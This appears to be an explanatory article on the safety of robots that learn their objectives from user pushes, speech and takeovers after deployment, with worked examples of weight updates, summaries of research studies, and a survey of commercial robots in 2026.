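# Safety of physical robots that update their objectives from live user feedback after deployment

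## Robots that keep learning what their users want

Some robots keep learning what their users want after being sold. Such a robot treats a push on its arm, a spoken objection or a choice between two ways of doing a job as evidence of its user's preferences, and adjusts its later behaviour to fit. This creates a safety problem because any testing before sale was done on an earlier version of the robot.

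Researchers have built robots that learn from a push, much as in this hypothetical example. A robot that carries drinks to care home residents brings tea to a woman in an armchair, and its arm swings close to her face. She pushes the arm away. The next day, the robot brings the tea by a path that keeps farther from her.

The robot's objective changed between Monday and Tuesday. An objective, also called a reward function, is the rule a robot uses to score possible behaviours and choose between them. It adds up features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as distance from a person or height above a table. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts and in which direction. Suppose the tea robot scores a path by multiplying the distance in metres between its arm and the nearest face by a weight, then subtracting the length of the trip in seconds. A direct path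 passes 0.3 metres from the woman's face and takes 8 seconds; a wide one passes at 0.8 metres and takes 10. If the weight on distance is 2, the direct path scores 0.6 − 8 = −7.4 and the wide path 1.6 − 10 = −8.4, so the robot goes direct. If the weight is 5, the scores are −6.5 and −6, and the robot goes wide. Nobody programmed the wide path; the robot takes it because the weight changed. The new weight will also affect its path past every other resident, including one who cannot reach that far for a cup.

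The policy is the rule or network that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In some robots it is a planner that looks for the highest-scoring path on each trip, so a new weight takes effect at once. In others it is a neural network that engineers trained beforehand, and a new objective alters behaviour only after more training. (Engineers also use the word "weights" for the internal numbers of such a network. Here a weight is always a number in the objective.)

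Many robots would not have learned from the woman's push on Monday, and she would have had to push again on Tuesday. Under impedance control, a common method for moving an arm near people, the arm acts like a spring, giving way when someone pushes it and returning to its planned path when they let go. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), an article from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, describes an alternative in which the robot treats a push as a sign that its objective was wrong. The robot senses the force and estimates the path the person would have preferred. It compares that path with its own, feature by feature, shifts its weights in the direction of the difference, and plans again. The new behaviour may draw another push, which starts the process again. Running this loop while the robot is in use is called online reward learning.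 The push is a correction, meaning any feedback that changes or objects to what the robot is doing, whether by force, by speech, by taking over the controls or by editing the scene.

To infer an objective from a push, the Berkeley researchers assume that a person is more likely to make a given push the better the resulting behaviour would score under the objective they have in mind. They tested the method on a real robot with ten participants and three household tasks. In each task they gave the robot a wrong objective, which made it tilt a cup, keep too far from the table, or carry its load over a laptop. With learning switched on, participants got the right behaviour sooner and with less effort than under impedance control alone. However, the study was small, the researchers had planted the errors, and the learning only had to help with the current task. Robohub notes that how and when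 to carry a learned objective over to new tasks was still an open question. A care-home robot would face a version of this question soon after deployment.

A robot's behaviour can also change because it gets better at the same job. Amazon says its warehouse robot Vulcan, which has a sense of touch, learns from its own failures how different objects behave when it handles them. Learning to grip a sock more securely doesn't change the robot's aim. A robot's behaviour also changes when it obeys a command. The home humanoid NEO can turn one spoken or typed request into movements, according to its maker in AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*. A request to pack a lunch box sets the task for the next few minutes, but it need not alter how the robot balances speed and care when it packs anything else.

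Testers need to know whether a robot's skill or its objective has changed. They can measure a change in skill by the same standard as before, but when the objective changes, the robot can improve by its own score while getting worse by the tester's. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside. A woman in an armchair who pushes the robot's arm away may want more room every day, or she may have been about to sneeze, and the force on the arm could be the same.

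### Three ways for feedback to last

In the tea example, the robot stores the change compactly, as a revised weight. An engineer with a full log could see that the weight on distance rose from 2 on Monday to 5 on Tuesday, and could find the push that came between. Restoring the old weight is easy if the robot has saved it, but the earlier objective is lost if the software overwrites each value with the next. Even a complete log of forces and weights would not show why the user pushed the robot.

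A robot can instead store what it has learned as text or as entries in a memory, and consult them when it decides what to do. Its policy stays the same, but the behaviours it favours change because the policy now takes in lines such as "prefers the cup on her left". ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, keeps relevant information from conversations and choices in a user profile and uses it in later conversations and suggestions, according to The Robot Report. Such a record has the advantage that a person can read it and object to it. ElliQ's users can ask it to forget details or ask the company to delete their data, Fortune (2026) reported. However, a person cannot tell from the profile how much a stored sentence will affect the robot's behaviour in a situation that nobody foresaw when the robot stored it.

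The maker can also collect data from many robots, retrain a shared model on its own computers and send the result back as a software update. The maker then holds the record, which can include the data, the training run and a numbered version of the software, and it can test the model before releasing it. But one resident's push becomes a single item among perhaps millions. Engineers may be able to identify the first software version that made robots keep their distance from faces without being able to trace that behavior to her push. The update also reaches people who gave no feedback.

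A single product can combine these routes, and advertisements for robots that "learn" rarely distinguish between them. The difference matters greatly for safety because a change to the weights on the robot can take effect within seconds, before anyone at the company knows of it.

### What robots on the market in late 2026 learn from users

According to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), most robots in use are still industrial machines that repeat one task, and there are about 5 million of them. Humanoids are far fewer, but shipments are projected to rise from roughly 2,500 in 2024 to about 82,000 in 2026.

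NEO comes with the broadest promises of learning of any home robot. Its maker, 1X, opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 and planned the first deliveries for 2026. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a memory that lets the robot recall earlier conversations and adapt its responses, which is the memory route. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which helps the robot learn the chore. 1X also adds abilities through software updates. The owner therefore supplies facts and requests, while 1X supplies the demonstrations and the new model. Much of what that model contains comes from other sources. The eWeek article *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* describes a system that learns from internet video of people doing things.

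Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, rents out humanoid cleaners at $30 an hour in a pilot that CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* put at up to 1,000 households. A remote operator oversees each robot throughout and decides when to let it do a task alone and when to steer, as *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reported in December. A customer who dislikes how the robot wipes the counter is therefore dealing with a person, whatever the company later does with its data. Tesla's Optimus is not yet an example because customer deliveries are still a year away, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

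Learning in warehouse robots concerns skill. Chain Store Age reports that Vulcan recognises when it cannot move an item and can ask a human partner to step in. It learns more about objects such as socks and toothpaste tubes than about what the partner wants. Digit, a humanoid that carries totes, had reached nine customer sites by September 2026 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). According to NVIDIA, which supplies the simulator, Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, trains it in simulation to stay upright before deploying it.

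Hospitals have the clearest example of central retraining. Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, fetches supplies and medicines for nurses in more than 25 American hospitals. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, began rolling out a second version in August 2026. Diligent trains the robots' software in the cloud on the whole fleet's experience and sends them the updates, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Diligent Robotics (2025) said the new version started from three years of data and over 1.25 million deliveries. *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, by its parent company Serve Robotics, sets the goal of a single pool of learning for hospital robots and pavement delivery robots, so an encounter on a pavement could one day change what a robot does on a ward. Separately from this training, Diligent's designers changed the handles in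 response to nurses' comments.

*Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, an account of the earlier Moxi, mentions that when the robot faces an unfamiliar task, a person can take hold of its arm and move it through the action. This looks much like the armchair case, but the person is showing the robot how to do something, not correcting how it ranks its options.

ElliQ is the best candidate for an exception. *Intuition Robotics raises $36M for cognitive agents for seniors, smart vehicles* (Demaitre, 2020) reports the company's claim that it combined rules written by experts with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts behaviour by trial and reward, and that ElliQ "drifts" towards a more personal style as it studies its user. This is learning from a live user in the home, though it is unclear from the article whether it runs on the device or on the company's servers. ElliQ also seems to learn how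 to pursue its goals rather than which goals to pursue, since Intuition Robotics describes an agent that works towards defined goals and chooses when and how to act on them. If the goal is to get someone to exercise, learning that she responds better before ten in the morning doesn't change the goal. ElliQ also sits on a table and talks, and has no arm that could hit someone.

None of these makers describes a robot with arms that updates the weights of its own objective from its user's pushes and objections while it works. This kind of on-robot reward learning appears to be confined to research. A company's silence is weaker evidence than a denial, since it might not advertise such a feature or might call it something else, but the research literature supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026), which proposes robot pets as a setting for such work, treats learning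 continuously from people during long deployments as an open problem. It does cite an older consumer product, Sony's robot dog AIBO, whose learning mechanisms changed its behaviour over time, but adds that engineers had largely specified in advance how such animal-like robots behave.

### What a body adds

Software that learns the wrong lesson from its users can give bad answers that people act on, but a robot acts on its own errors. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a machine that behaves as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. This assumes a fixed error rate. If the robot's objective changes, its error rate can change too, and testing before the sale will not reveal by how much.

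Makers do design for contact. 1X's *NEO Home Robot* lists a soft body and covered joints that cannot pinch, alongside hands that can move at 8 metres a second and a frame that can lift 154 pounds (70 kilograms). Padding softens a blow, but it does not help with a scald or a resident who has swallowed someone else's pills, and correcting the robot afterwards cannot undo either. A robot that learns from corrections usually has to make the mistake first. If it is serving tea, it has to pass the cup too close to a woman's face before she has reason to push it away, and to push it she must put her hand on a moving machine that is holding a hot drink.

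A robot that learns from its user can also affect other people in the room. Menik and Jayalath raise this point about privacy, since a robot that adapts to a household must watch everyone there, including visitors, for long periods. The point also applies to injury, because a robot that learns to take a wider path around one armchair may pass closer to the person in the next, who has never touched the robot and did not agree to help train it.

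## How a correction changes the robot's objective

Engineers have traditionally designed robot arms to treat a push as a disturbance. Some arms resist the push and keep to their planned path, while others go limp on contact so the person can move them freely. Impedance control, which Neville Hogan proposed in 1985, falls between the two. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out that all these arms return to their original plan once the person lets go. That plan was the best one under the robot's objective, so returning to it amounts to assuming the objective was right.

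Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan proposed the alternative in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), the conference paper that introduced the Berkeley method of learning from pushes. They treated each push as evidence of the person's objective, which the robot cannot observe directly. The robot can measure its joint positions, but it has to estimate the weights in that objective from the forces on its arm.

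This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decision-making in which part of the situation is hidden. An ideal robot would consider every set of weights the person might have and choose movements that allow for what it may learn later. That calculation is far too slow for a robot that has to respond while the person's hand is still on it. Losey and colleagues mention a toy problem with a four-dimensional state that recent software could not solve exactly within a second. The state of a seven-joint arm has fourteen dimensions, for the position and speed of each joint, plus one for each feature.

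### From a push to new weights

The robot scores a path with the formula

R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a path, Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along it, and θ is the list of weights. The dot means the robot multiplies each total by its weight and adds the results, as the tea robot did with distance and time.

A push acts on the arm at one moment, but the robot needs a whole path to compare with its plan. It gets one by bending the plan in the direction of the push:

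ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

The planned path is ξ_r, the force of the person's push is U_h, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A spreads the bend smoothly over neighbouring points and keeps the start and end fixed. Without A, the push would move a single point and leave a spike in the path. The bent path, ξ_h, is the robot's estimate of what the person wanted.

The researchers can now write their assumption about how people push as a formula that also counts effort. The probability of a bent path is proportional to exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²), where λ is the cost of effort. The robot looks for the weights that best explain all the pushes so far without straying too far from its starting weights, θ⁰. It therefore maximises

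Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ⁰‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over the pushes. Setting the derivative to zero gives a very short rule:

new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The weight on a feature goes up if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned one, and down if it has less. In the derivation, a large step size α means little confidence in the starting weights, so each push changes them a lot. If α is fixed, the hundredth push changes the weights as much as a first push of the same shape. A run that nobody interrupts leaves the weights unchanged, even if many people watched it and were satisfied.

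The robot uses the new weights to recompute the highest-scoring path and follows it under impedance control, so the older method still determines how the arm feels to the touch. Losey and colleagues had the robot replan from the start of the task each time, rather than from the arm's current position. If it always replanned from the current position, the person would feel no resistance and could not tell by touch whether the plan still needed correcting.

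The rule runs fast enough for live use because it simplifies the ideal calculation. The robot plans as if it were about to find out the person's true weights, so it never moves just to gather information. It keeps a single best guess of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set. It compares whole paths rather than working out the best action for every position the arm could be in. Laplace's approximation replaces a sum over every path the person might have preferred.

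Losey and colleagues tested how much most of these shortcuts worsen the robot's performance, using a simulation simple enough to run without them. They measured regret, the gap in score between the ideal path and the path the robot took. Normalised regret was 0.62 with the shortcuts and 0.55 without. That difference is small, but the simulated robot was a point moving in a plane with one unknown weight. Keeping a single guess also leaves the robot with no measure of its own uncertainty, a drawback that regret does not capture. The robot acts on a weight based on one push as firmly as on a weight based on fifty.

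### A worked example

Suppose a robot carries a cup across a table with a laptop on it. Its objective has two features, the cup's average height above the table and its average distance from the laptop, both in metres. (The real system scales each feature to between 0 and 1 and sums it along the path.) The weight on height starts at 0, so height doesn't affect the score, and the weight on distance starts at 0.10. The step size is 0.5.

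The robot plans a path 0.50 m above the table and 0.40 m from the laptop. Someone who thinks the cup would break if it fell from there pushes the arm down. The bent path is 0.20 m lower, and it is also 0.05 m closer to the laptop. The weights change by −0.10 and −0.025:

- height: 0 + 0.5 × (−0.20) = −0.10
- distance: 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.075

Height now counts against a path. The robot scores its options again, and for simplicity it has only four:

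| Path | Height (m) | Distance (m) | Score before push | Score after push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original plan | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.0400 | −0.0200 |
| The path as bent by the push | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.0350 | −0.0038 |
| Low, going around the laptop | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.0380 | 0.0085 |
| Very low, close past the laptop | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0150 | 0.0013 |

The robot lowers the cup and goes around the laptop for the rest of the trip, a path the person never showed it. The push brought the cup down to 0.30 m, and the planner, which now penalizes height, lowered it further to 0.20 m. The push also cut the weight on distance by a quarter, although the person may have had no opinion about the laptop.

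The result depends heavily on the step size, so whoever sets it before sale decides how much one push from a stranger can change the robot's objective. With a step size of 0.02, the original plan would still have scored higher (0.0376 against 0.0368), and the person would have had to push again. With a step size of 1, the weights would have become −0.20 and 0.05, and the robot would have carried the drink close past the laptop, because that path would have scored −0.0125 against −0.0210 for the way around.

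A more cautious design could keep the bent path and leave the robot's objective unchanged. Losey and colleagues simulated this with a user who wanted a cup kept away from a laptop. The robot that updated its objective avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections, while the robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the user. Bending the path also helps only with the current trip, whereas a robot that has learned to move closer to one table will move closer to the next one.

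### Tests with people

In the 2017 study by Bajcsy and colleagues, ten participants used a seven-jointed Kinova arm. They did each of the three household tasks twice with learning and twice with impedance control alone. Each run took 15 seconds, and each task had one wrong weight in the robot's objective. The researchers could not measure what people privately wanted, so they chose the correct objective themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand.

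Learning significantly reduced the force participants used and the time they spent pushing, and kept the robot closer to the desired path (p < 0.0001 for each). On seven-point scales, participants rated how well the robot understood them at an average of 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without, and how little effort it demanded at 5.1 and 1.25. For how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response, the scores were 4.7 with learning and 4.9 without, and the difference was not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode". This matters for safety because people who cannot tell what the robot has learned from a push cannot check it.

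Losey and colleagues report this study again, along with another in which twelve people compared two versions of the update rule. One version changed the weights on every feature that the push altered. The other, a one-feature rule, changed only the weight on the feature that the push altered most. In the worked example, the one-feature rule would have left the weight on laptop distance at 0.10. In a task where the robot carried a cup both too high and at the wrong angle, the one-feature rule ended up with weights closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001). In another task, where only the height was wrong, it was better at keeping the angle correct but worse at fixing the height. The force people applied and the time they spent on corrections did not differ significantly between the rules.

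All 22 participants came from the Berkeley community and were 34 or younger, and 21 had a technical background. They corrected features that were easy to see, such as the tilt of a cup. Neither study shows how months of pushes from the same household would change the weights.

### Reading more from a correction

The basic rule treats each push as a separate event, which can be a mistake when one push only makes sense together with the next. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. A person can move only one arm at a time, so pushing the first arm towards the right spot squeezes or stretches the bag until they move the second. Taken alone, the first push looks like evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag.

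The method scores each candidate objective against the whole sequence of pushes. It adds up the rewards that the objective gives to the paths the pushes produced, with less weight on older paths, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares the total with the best that a person with that objective could have achieved in the same number of pushes. Finding that best sequence is slow, so the computer does it in advance for each candidate and stores the result. In a test with nine people and two real robot arms, the robot had to pick the right objective out of three. It succeeded 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push separately. Random guessing would succeed 33% of the time. However, the method needs a short list of candidate objectives, which may not include what a household wants.

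A robot can also learn from the timing of a correction. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse to the person in the moments before they stepped in. A model can then learn by comparing each of those moments with the next, and the corrected motion with the motion it replaced. Wang tested this in November 2026 on 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The corrected motions were especially useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while the moments beforehand were better for predicting when the person would intervene. The best model's predictions of that time were off by about a second on average. The combined method did about as well on people whose corrections it had not trained on. A robot that foresaw a correction could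 slow down before anyone had to touch it, but Wang has so far tested the models only on recorded data.

The size of a push is a less trustworthy signal than its direction. A harder push bends the robot's path further and so changes the weights more, so a strong visitor's shove could count for more than a frail resident's nudge. Also, once the robot is close to what the person wants, only a small correction still improves its motion, and one of ordinary size overshoots. In *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues use only the direction of a correction, such as "left" or "right". They assume that each correction points in a direction that would improve the motion, and half of all possible corrections meet this condition no matter how close the robot already is to what the person wants.

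Each directional correction rules out every set of weights under which it would have made things worse, and the robot takes its next guess from the sets that remain. Jin and colleagues proved that the guesses converge on the true weights as long as the assumption holds. Their method succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than existing methods in a user study with two games and in flights with a real quadrotor drone. However, a correction in the wrong direction can rule out the true weights, so they let the robot average several corrections before ruling out more sets.

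### Questions, words and edited scenes

People can also teach a robot by demonstrating a task from start to finish, or by watching two attempts and choosing the better one. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) treats all three kinds of feedback as comparisons. A demonstration should score higher than slightly distorted copies of itself, a correction higher than the stretch of motion it replaced, and a chosen attempt higher than the rejected one. If the robot's current objective scores two motions at 0.8 and 0.3, the modeled chance that a person prefers the first is e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^0.3), or 62%. Training adjusts the objective to make the choices people made more probable.

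The objective in this system is a neural network that scores the robot's situation directly, so engineers don't have to list the features in advance. In simulations, older methods with a fixed list of features did as well or better when the list was complete, but the network usually did better when a feature was missing. The robot trains three such networks from different random starting points and averages their scores. The robot needs more feedback where the three disagree, and a single network would not provide this measure of uncertainty. It can then show the person two motions that the networks rank differently and ask which is better. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that picking the most informative comparison made learning ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods.

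Once Mehta and Losey's robot has an objective, it calculates its motion instead of learning it by trial and error near the person. Designers can add limits on speed or workspace to that calculation. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that without such limits they cannot guarantee that the robot will learn to behave safely around people.

Speech lets a person say which part of the behaviour was wrong. "Cut larger slices" is only about the slices, whereas a push on the arm changes height, distance and angle together. Bıyık and colleagues trained a system to translate between words and robot motions, so that it can convert a comment into a change in the objective. People taught it almost twice as fast with comments as by comparing pairs of motions, partly because they had to watch only one motion before commenting. A related system, ReWiND, learns from a few demonstration videos to score a robot's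 progress on a task described in words. The robot then practises and uses these scores to improve, so it needs the trial and error that Mehta and Losey avoided.

Some of an owner's preferences have little to do with how the arm moves. If the owner wants cups kept away from a laptop, dragging the arm aside is ambiguous, since it also moves the arm away from the edge of the table and from anything else near the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes letting people correct the scene instead of the motion. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects in a virtual copy of the room until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable.

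Ngui and colleagues tested the idea on a scene in which a harmless cup stood beside a laptop that the robot had to avoid. When the feedback came from moving the arm, every model learned to avoid the general area where both objects stood. When it came from moving the laptop, one model, which used spatial relations that the researchers had specified by hand, learned to avoid the laptop itself. Two others, which had to learn the relations themselves, kept the robot away from too wide an area. So far, the method produces new features but not weights. The researchers also made all the edits themselves, so it is unknown whether ordinary users would find it natural to rearrange a virtual kitchen.

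### Retraining a policy from takeovers

Many robots have no explicit objective that a correction could change. Their policy is a neural network that maps camera images directly to movements. If such a robot makes a mistake, a person can take over and finish the job. Engineers can then add a recording of the person's actions to the training data and retrain the network to copy them. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning, or human-gated behaviour cloning when the person decides when to take over. Remote operators like those who steer Tau Robotics' cleaning humanoids could supply such recordings every working day.

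Mehta and Losey compared human-gated behaviour cloning with their own method in a study of 15 people. Each person taught a robot arm one of three tasks using four methods, giving six pieces of feedback for each method. Their method did significantly better than cloning on only one task, keeping the arm away from the user. Participants judged that it had learned better, but they were not significantly more willing to use it again. The study also provides little evidence about takeovers. Participants in the cloning condition could have corrected parts of the robot's motion, but after two demonstrations it was still so far off that they chose to demonstrate the whole task every time.

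A takeover gives the robot more information than it uses by simply copying the person. Bıyık describes earlier methods that gave the robot a fixed penalty whenever someone intervened, or that marked the moments before the intervention as off limits. Both approaches discard what the person did next. MILE, a newer method, assumes that people step in when they expect the robot to do worse than they would by more than some margin. It therefore also learns from the times when nobody stepped in, which the 2017 rule ignores. Wang adapted MILE to learn values instead of a policy and found that this version was worse at inferring the goals of people it had not trained on.

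The two approaches require different work from a safety engineer. If the weight on height has fallen by 0.10, the engineer can put the new number into a simulator and look for rooms where it leads to a dangerous path. This search is needed because a planner can produce paths that nobody has demonstrated, as the cup robot did. A cloned policy copies recorded human behaviour, but it has no score for ranking its options when a situation differs from the recordings. Retraining also changes a huge number of internal values at once, none of which stands for height or distance, so the engineer has to retest the robot's behaviour from the start. Mehta and Losey's networks fall in between, because they provide a score that an engineer can test on any motion but contain no single number that shows how much weight the robot now gives to keeping a cup low.

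## When the robot learns the wrong lesson from a correction

In the worked example, a push meant only to lower the cup also moved it 0.05 m closer to the laptop, so the robot reduced the weight it gave to distance from the laptop. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It is hard to avoid because someone who pulls a cup towards the table may well tilt it too.

The first accident did no harm because the robot still went around the laptop, but accidents can add up. Suppose the person thinks the cup is still too high and gives a second, gentler push, which lowers it by 0.10 m and again brings it 0.05 m closer to the laptop. The table compares the rule that changes every weight with the one-feature rule.

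| | Every weight changes | One weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Height and distance weights after first push | −0.10 and 0.075 | −0.10 and 0.10 |
| Height and distance weights after second push | −0.15 and 0.05 | −0.15 and 0.10 |
| Score of going low, around the laptop | −0.0110 | 0.0080 |
| Score of going very low, close past the laptop | −0.0075 | 0.0000 |
| Path the robot takes | Close past the laptop | Around the laptop |

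Suppose a person twice pushes a robot that is carrying a full cup, only to change how high it holds the cup. If the robot updates every weight in its objective, it then carries the cup close past a laptop, whereas if it updates only the weight on height, it keeps going around the laptop.

The one-feature rule assumes that a person means to change a single feature with each push. For each feature, the robot could work out how its best path would shift if that feature's weight changed slightly, then pick the shift that the push most resembles. That takes too long while someone is holding the arm. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, so the robot only has to find the feature that the push changed most. They also scale the features to be equally sensitive, because otherwise a feature measured in large numbers would always be chosen.

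In a simulation, a teacher wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. This teacher had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it used the one-feature rule. With a teacher who made no mistakes, the two rules produced the same behaviour.

The same four researchers first published the rule in 2018, and the twelve-person study described earlier tested it with real pushes. The clearest benefit came during teaching, when the weights for cup angle and height moved in the wrong direction significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Participants also reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they did not find it significantly easier to undo a wrong lesson once the robot had learned it, and the robot's paths during the task were about equally good under both rules. The researchers had told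 participants which rule was running and how it worked, which may have influenced their ratings.

### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

The one-feature rule always picks a feature, even when the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. In that case, no setting of the robot's weights can express what the person wants, which is called misspecification.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a case close to that of the woman in the armchair. A person pushes a robot's arm away because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot infers that she wants the arm nearer the table. For the rest of the task, it moves the arm lower but keeps it no farther from her.

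A robot that keeps a probability for every possible set of weights would make the same mistake, because those probabilities show which set is most likely to be right, assuming one of them is. More pushes of the same kind would only make the robot more confident that she cares about the table.

Bobu and colleagues look for a sign that none of the sets is right. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. She pushed mostly sideways, which is a wasteful way to lower an arm. The robot can measure the waste by calculating the gentlest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount, u\*, and comparing it with the actual push, u:

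β = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. A high β means the push was an efficient way to change the feature, so the person probably meant to change it.

For a simplified example with three dimensions, suppose that only the downward part of a push lowers the arm. Someone pushes with 5 newtons downward and 1 sideways. The gentlest push with the same effect is 5 newtons straight down, so β is 3 / 2(26 − 25) = 1.5. The woman pushes with 5 newtons downward and 12 sideways. The gentlest push is the same, but β is now 3 / 2(169 − 25), or about 0.01. (The real system measures torques at the arm's joints.)

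The robot then converts β into a probability that the push concerned a feature it has, using recordings of pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It multiplies the usual change in the weights by a fraction that rises with this probability. At a probability of 1 the robot learns as before, and at 0 it does not change its weights.

Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting an arm that carried a cup. Each person tried to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The researchers then replayed the pushes to versions of the robot that lacked some of these features. When the robot had the feature the person meant to change, β was significantly higher (p = 0.0017). When it lacked that feature, the push still changed its other features enough to teach it something false.

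A second study, also with 12 people, tested the method during live learning. When participants corrected something the robot had no feature for, its behaviour ended up significantly closer to what they wanted than with the ordinary rule (p = 0.001). When the robot did have the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), so the added caution did not measurably worsen its behaviour. Participants also noticed less unintended learning.

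The method stops the robot from learning something false but does not teach the robot what the woman wants, so she will have to push the arm away every time. The method can also miss a mismatch. If the arm is directly above her head and she pushes it down to get it out of her face, the push is an efficient way to lower the arm, so the robot will still learn the wrong lesson about the table.

### Adding, broadening and removing features

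Spoken objections are a promising source of features a robot lacks, because users often name what matters when they object. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, describes a system called FLEX that edits a robot's list of features in response to what a user says. The list can be wrong because it lacks a feature, includes an irrelevant one, or includes one that is too narrow, such as distance from laptops when the user cares about all electronics.

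When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX first prompts a language model to check whether the existing features cover the objection. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to measure it. FLEX then identifies the purpose behind the objection and, where appropriate, replaces a narrow feature with a broader one, such as replacing distance from the laptop with distance from electronics. Finally, it checks each feature and removes those that don't matter to the task. It learns the features' weights from demonstrations. The developers argue that words are good for conveying which features matter, but a demonstrated path is better for conveying how much they matter.

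Researchers tested each kind of edit in a simple simulated nine-by-nine grid, where a robot had to avoid hazards such as a hot stove. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. Of the three methods used for comparison, ALGAE can only add features, MFE starts with an exhaustive list and removes what seems irrelevant, and the third prompts the language model once for a new list.

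| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| MFE | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In 105 separate trials of each operation, FLEX still made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding features, 5.7% when broadening them and 3.8% when removing them. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. The high scores in the table suggest that many such errors do little harm in a small grid. The experiments used GPT-4o, an older language model, so newer ones may do better.

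Errors matter more when each edit builds on the last. The developers simulated this with a robot arm carrying coffee through five stages, changing the objects on the table in between:

1. The user mistakenly tells the robot to go near a wooden bowl, and it adds a feature for closeness to the bowl.
2. A laptop appears, and the user says not to spill on it. The robot adds a feature for distance from the laptop.
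3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop, so the two features pull the arm in opposite directions. The user says to ignore the bowl, and the robot removes that feature.
4. A phone lies where the laptop is. The robot avoids both, and the user is satisfied.
5. Someone takes the laptop away. The robot no longer has any reason to avoid the phone until the user objects and it broadens the laptop feature to all electronics.

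The fourth stage matters most for safety. The robot behaved perfectly, so an inspector watching it would have passed it. But it had no feature for the phone and avoided the phone only because of the laptop, an error that showed when one object was moved.

FLEX learned the intended objective after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The rival methods needed more corrections and got worse as corrections accumulated. They picked up spurious features, such as the one for the bowl, and overfitted to the latest arrangement of objects at the expense of earlier and later ones. This is troubling because an owner who corrects the robot often would make it worse.

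Twelve people then typed their own corrections for the same kinds of tasks. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and for leaving correct behaviour alone (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than MFE only for understanding (p = 0.031). Participants watched a simulated arm because some rival methods made the real one move erratically. The developers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the objective by the end of the sequence. However, nobody has yet corrected a real robot running FLEX while it worked.

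The system relies on a language model's common sense, which the developers say works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or surprising ones. If an owner wants cups kept away from one laptop because she is watching a film on it, the robot may start taking detours around every phone in the house. FLEX also ignores degree in users' comments. "Stay even further away from the laptop" refers to a feature the robot already has, so the request for more distance does not change that feature's weight.

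### Corrections that come late

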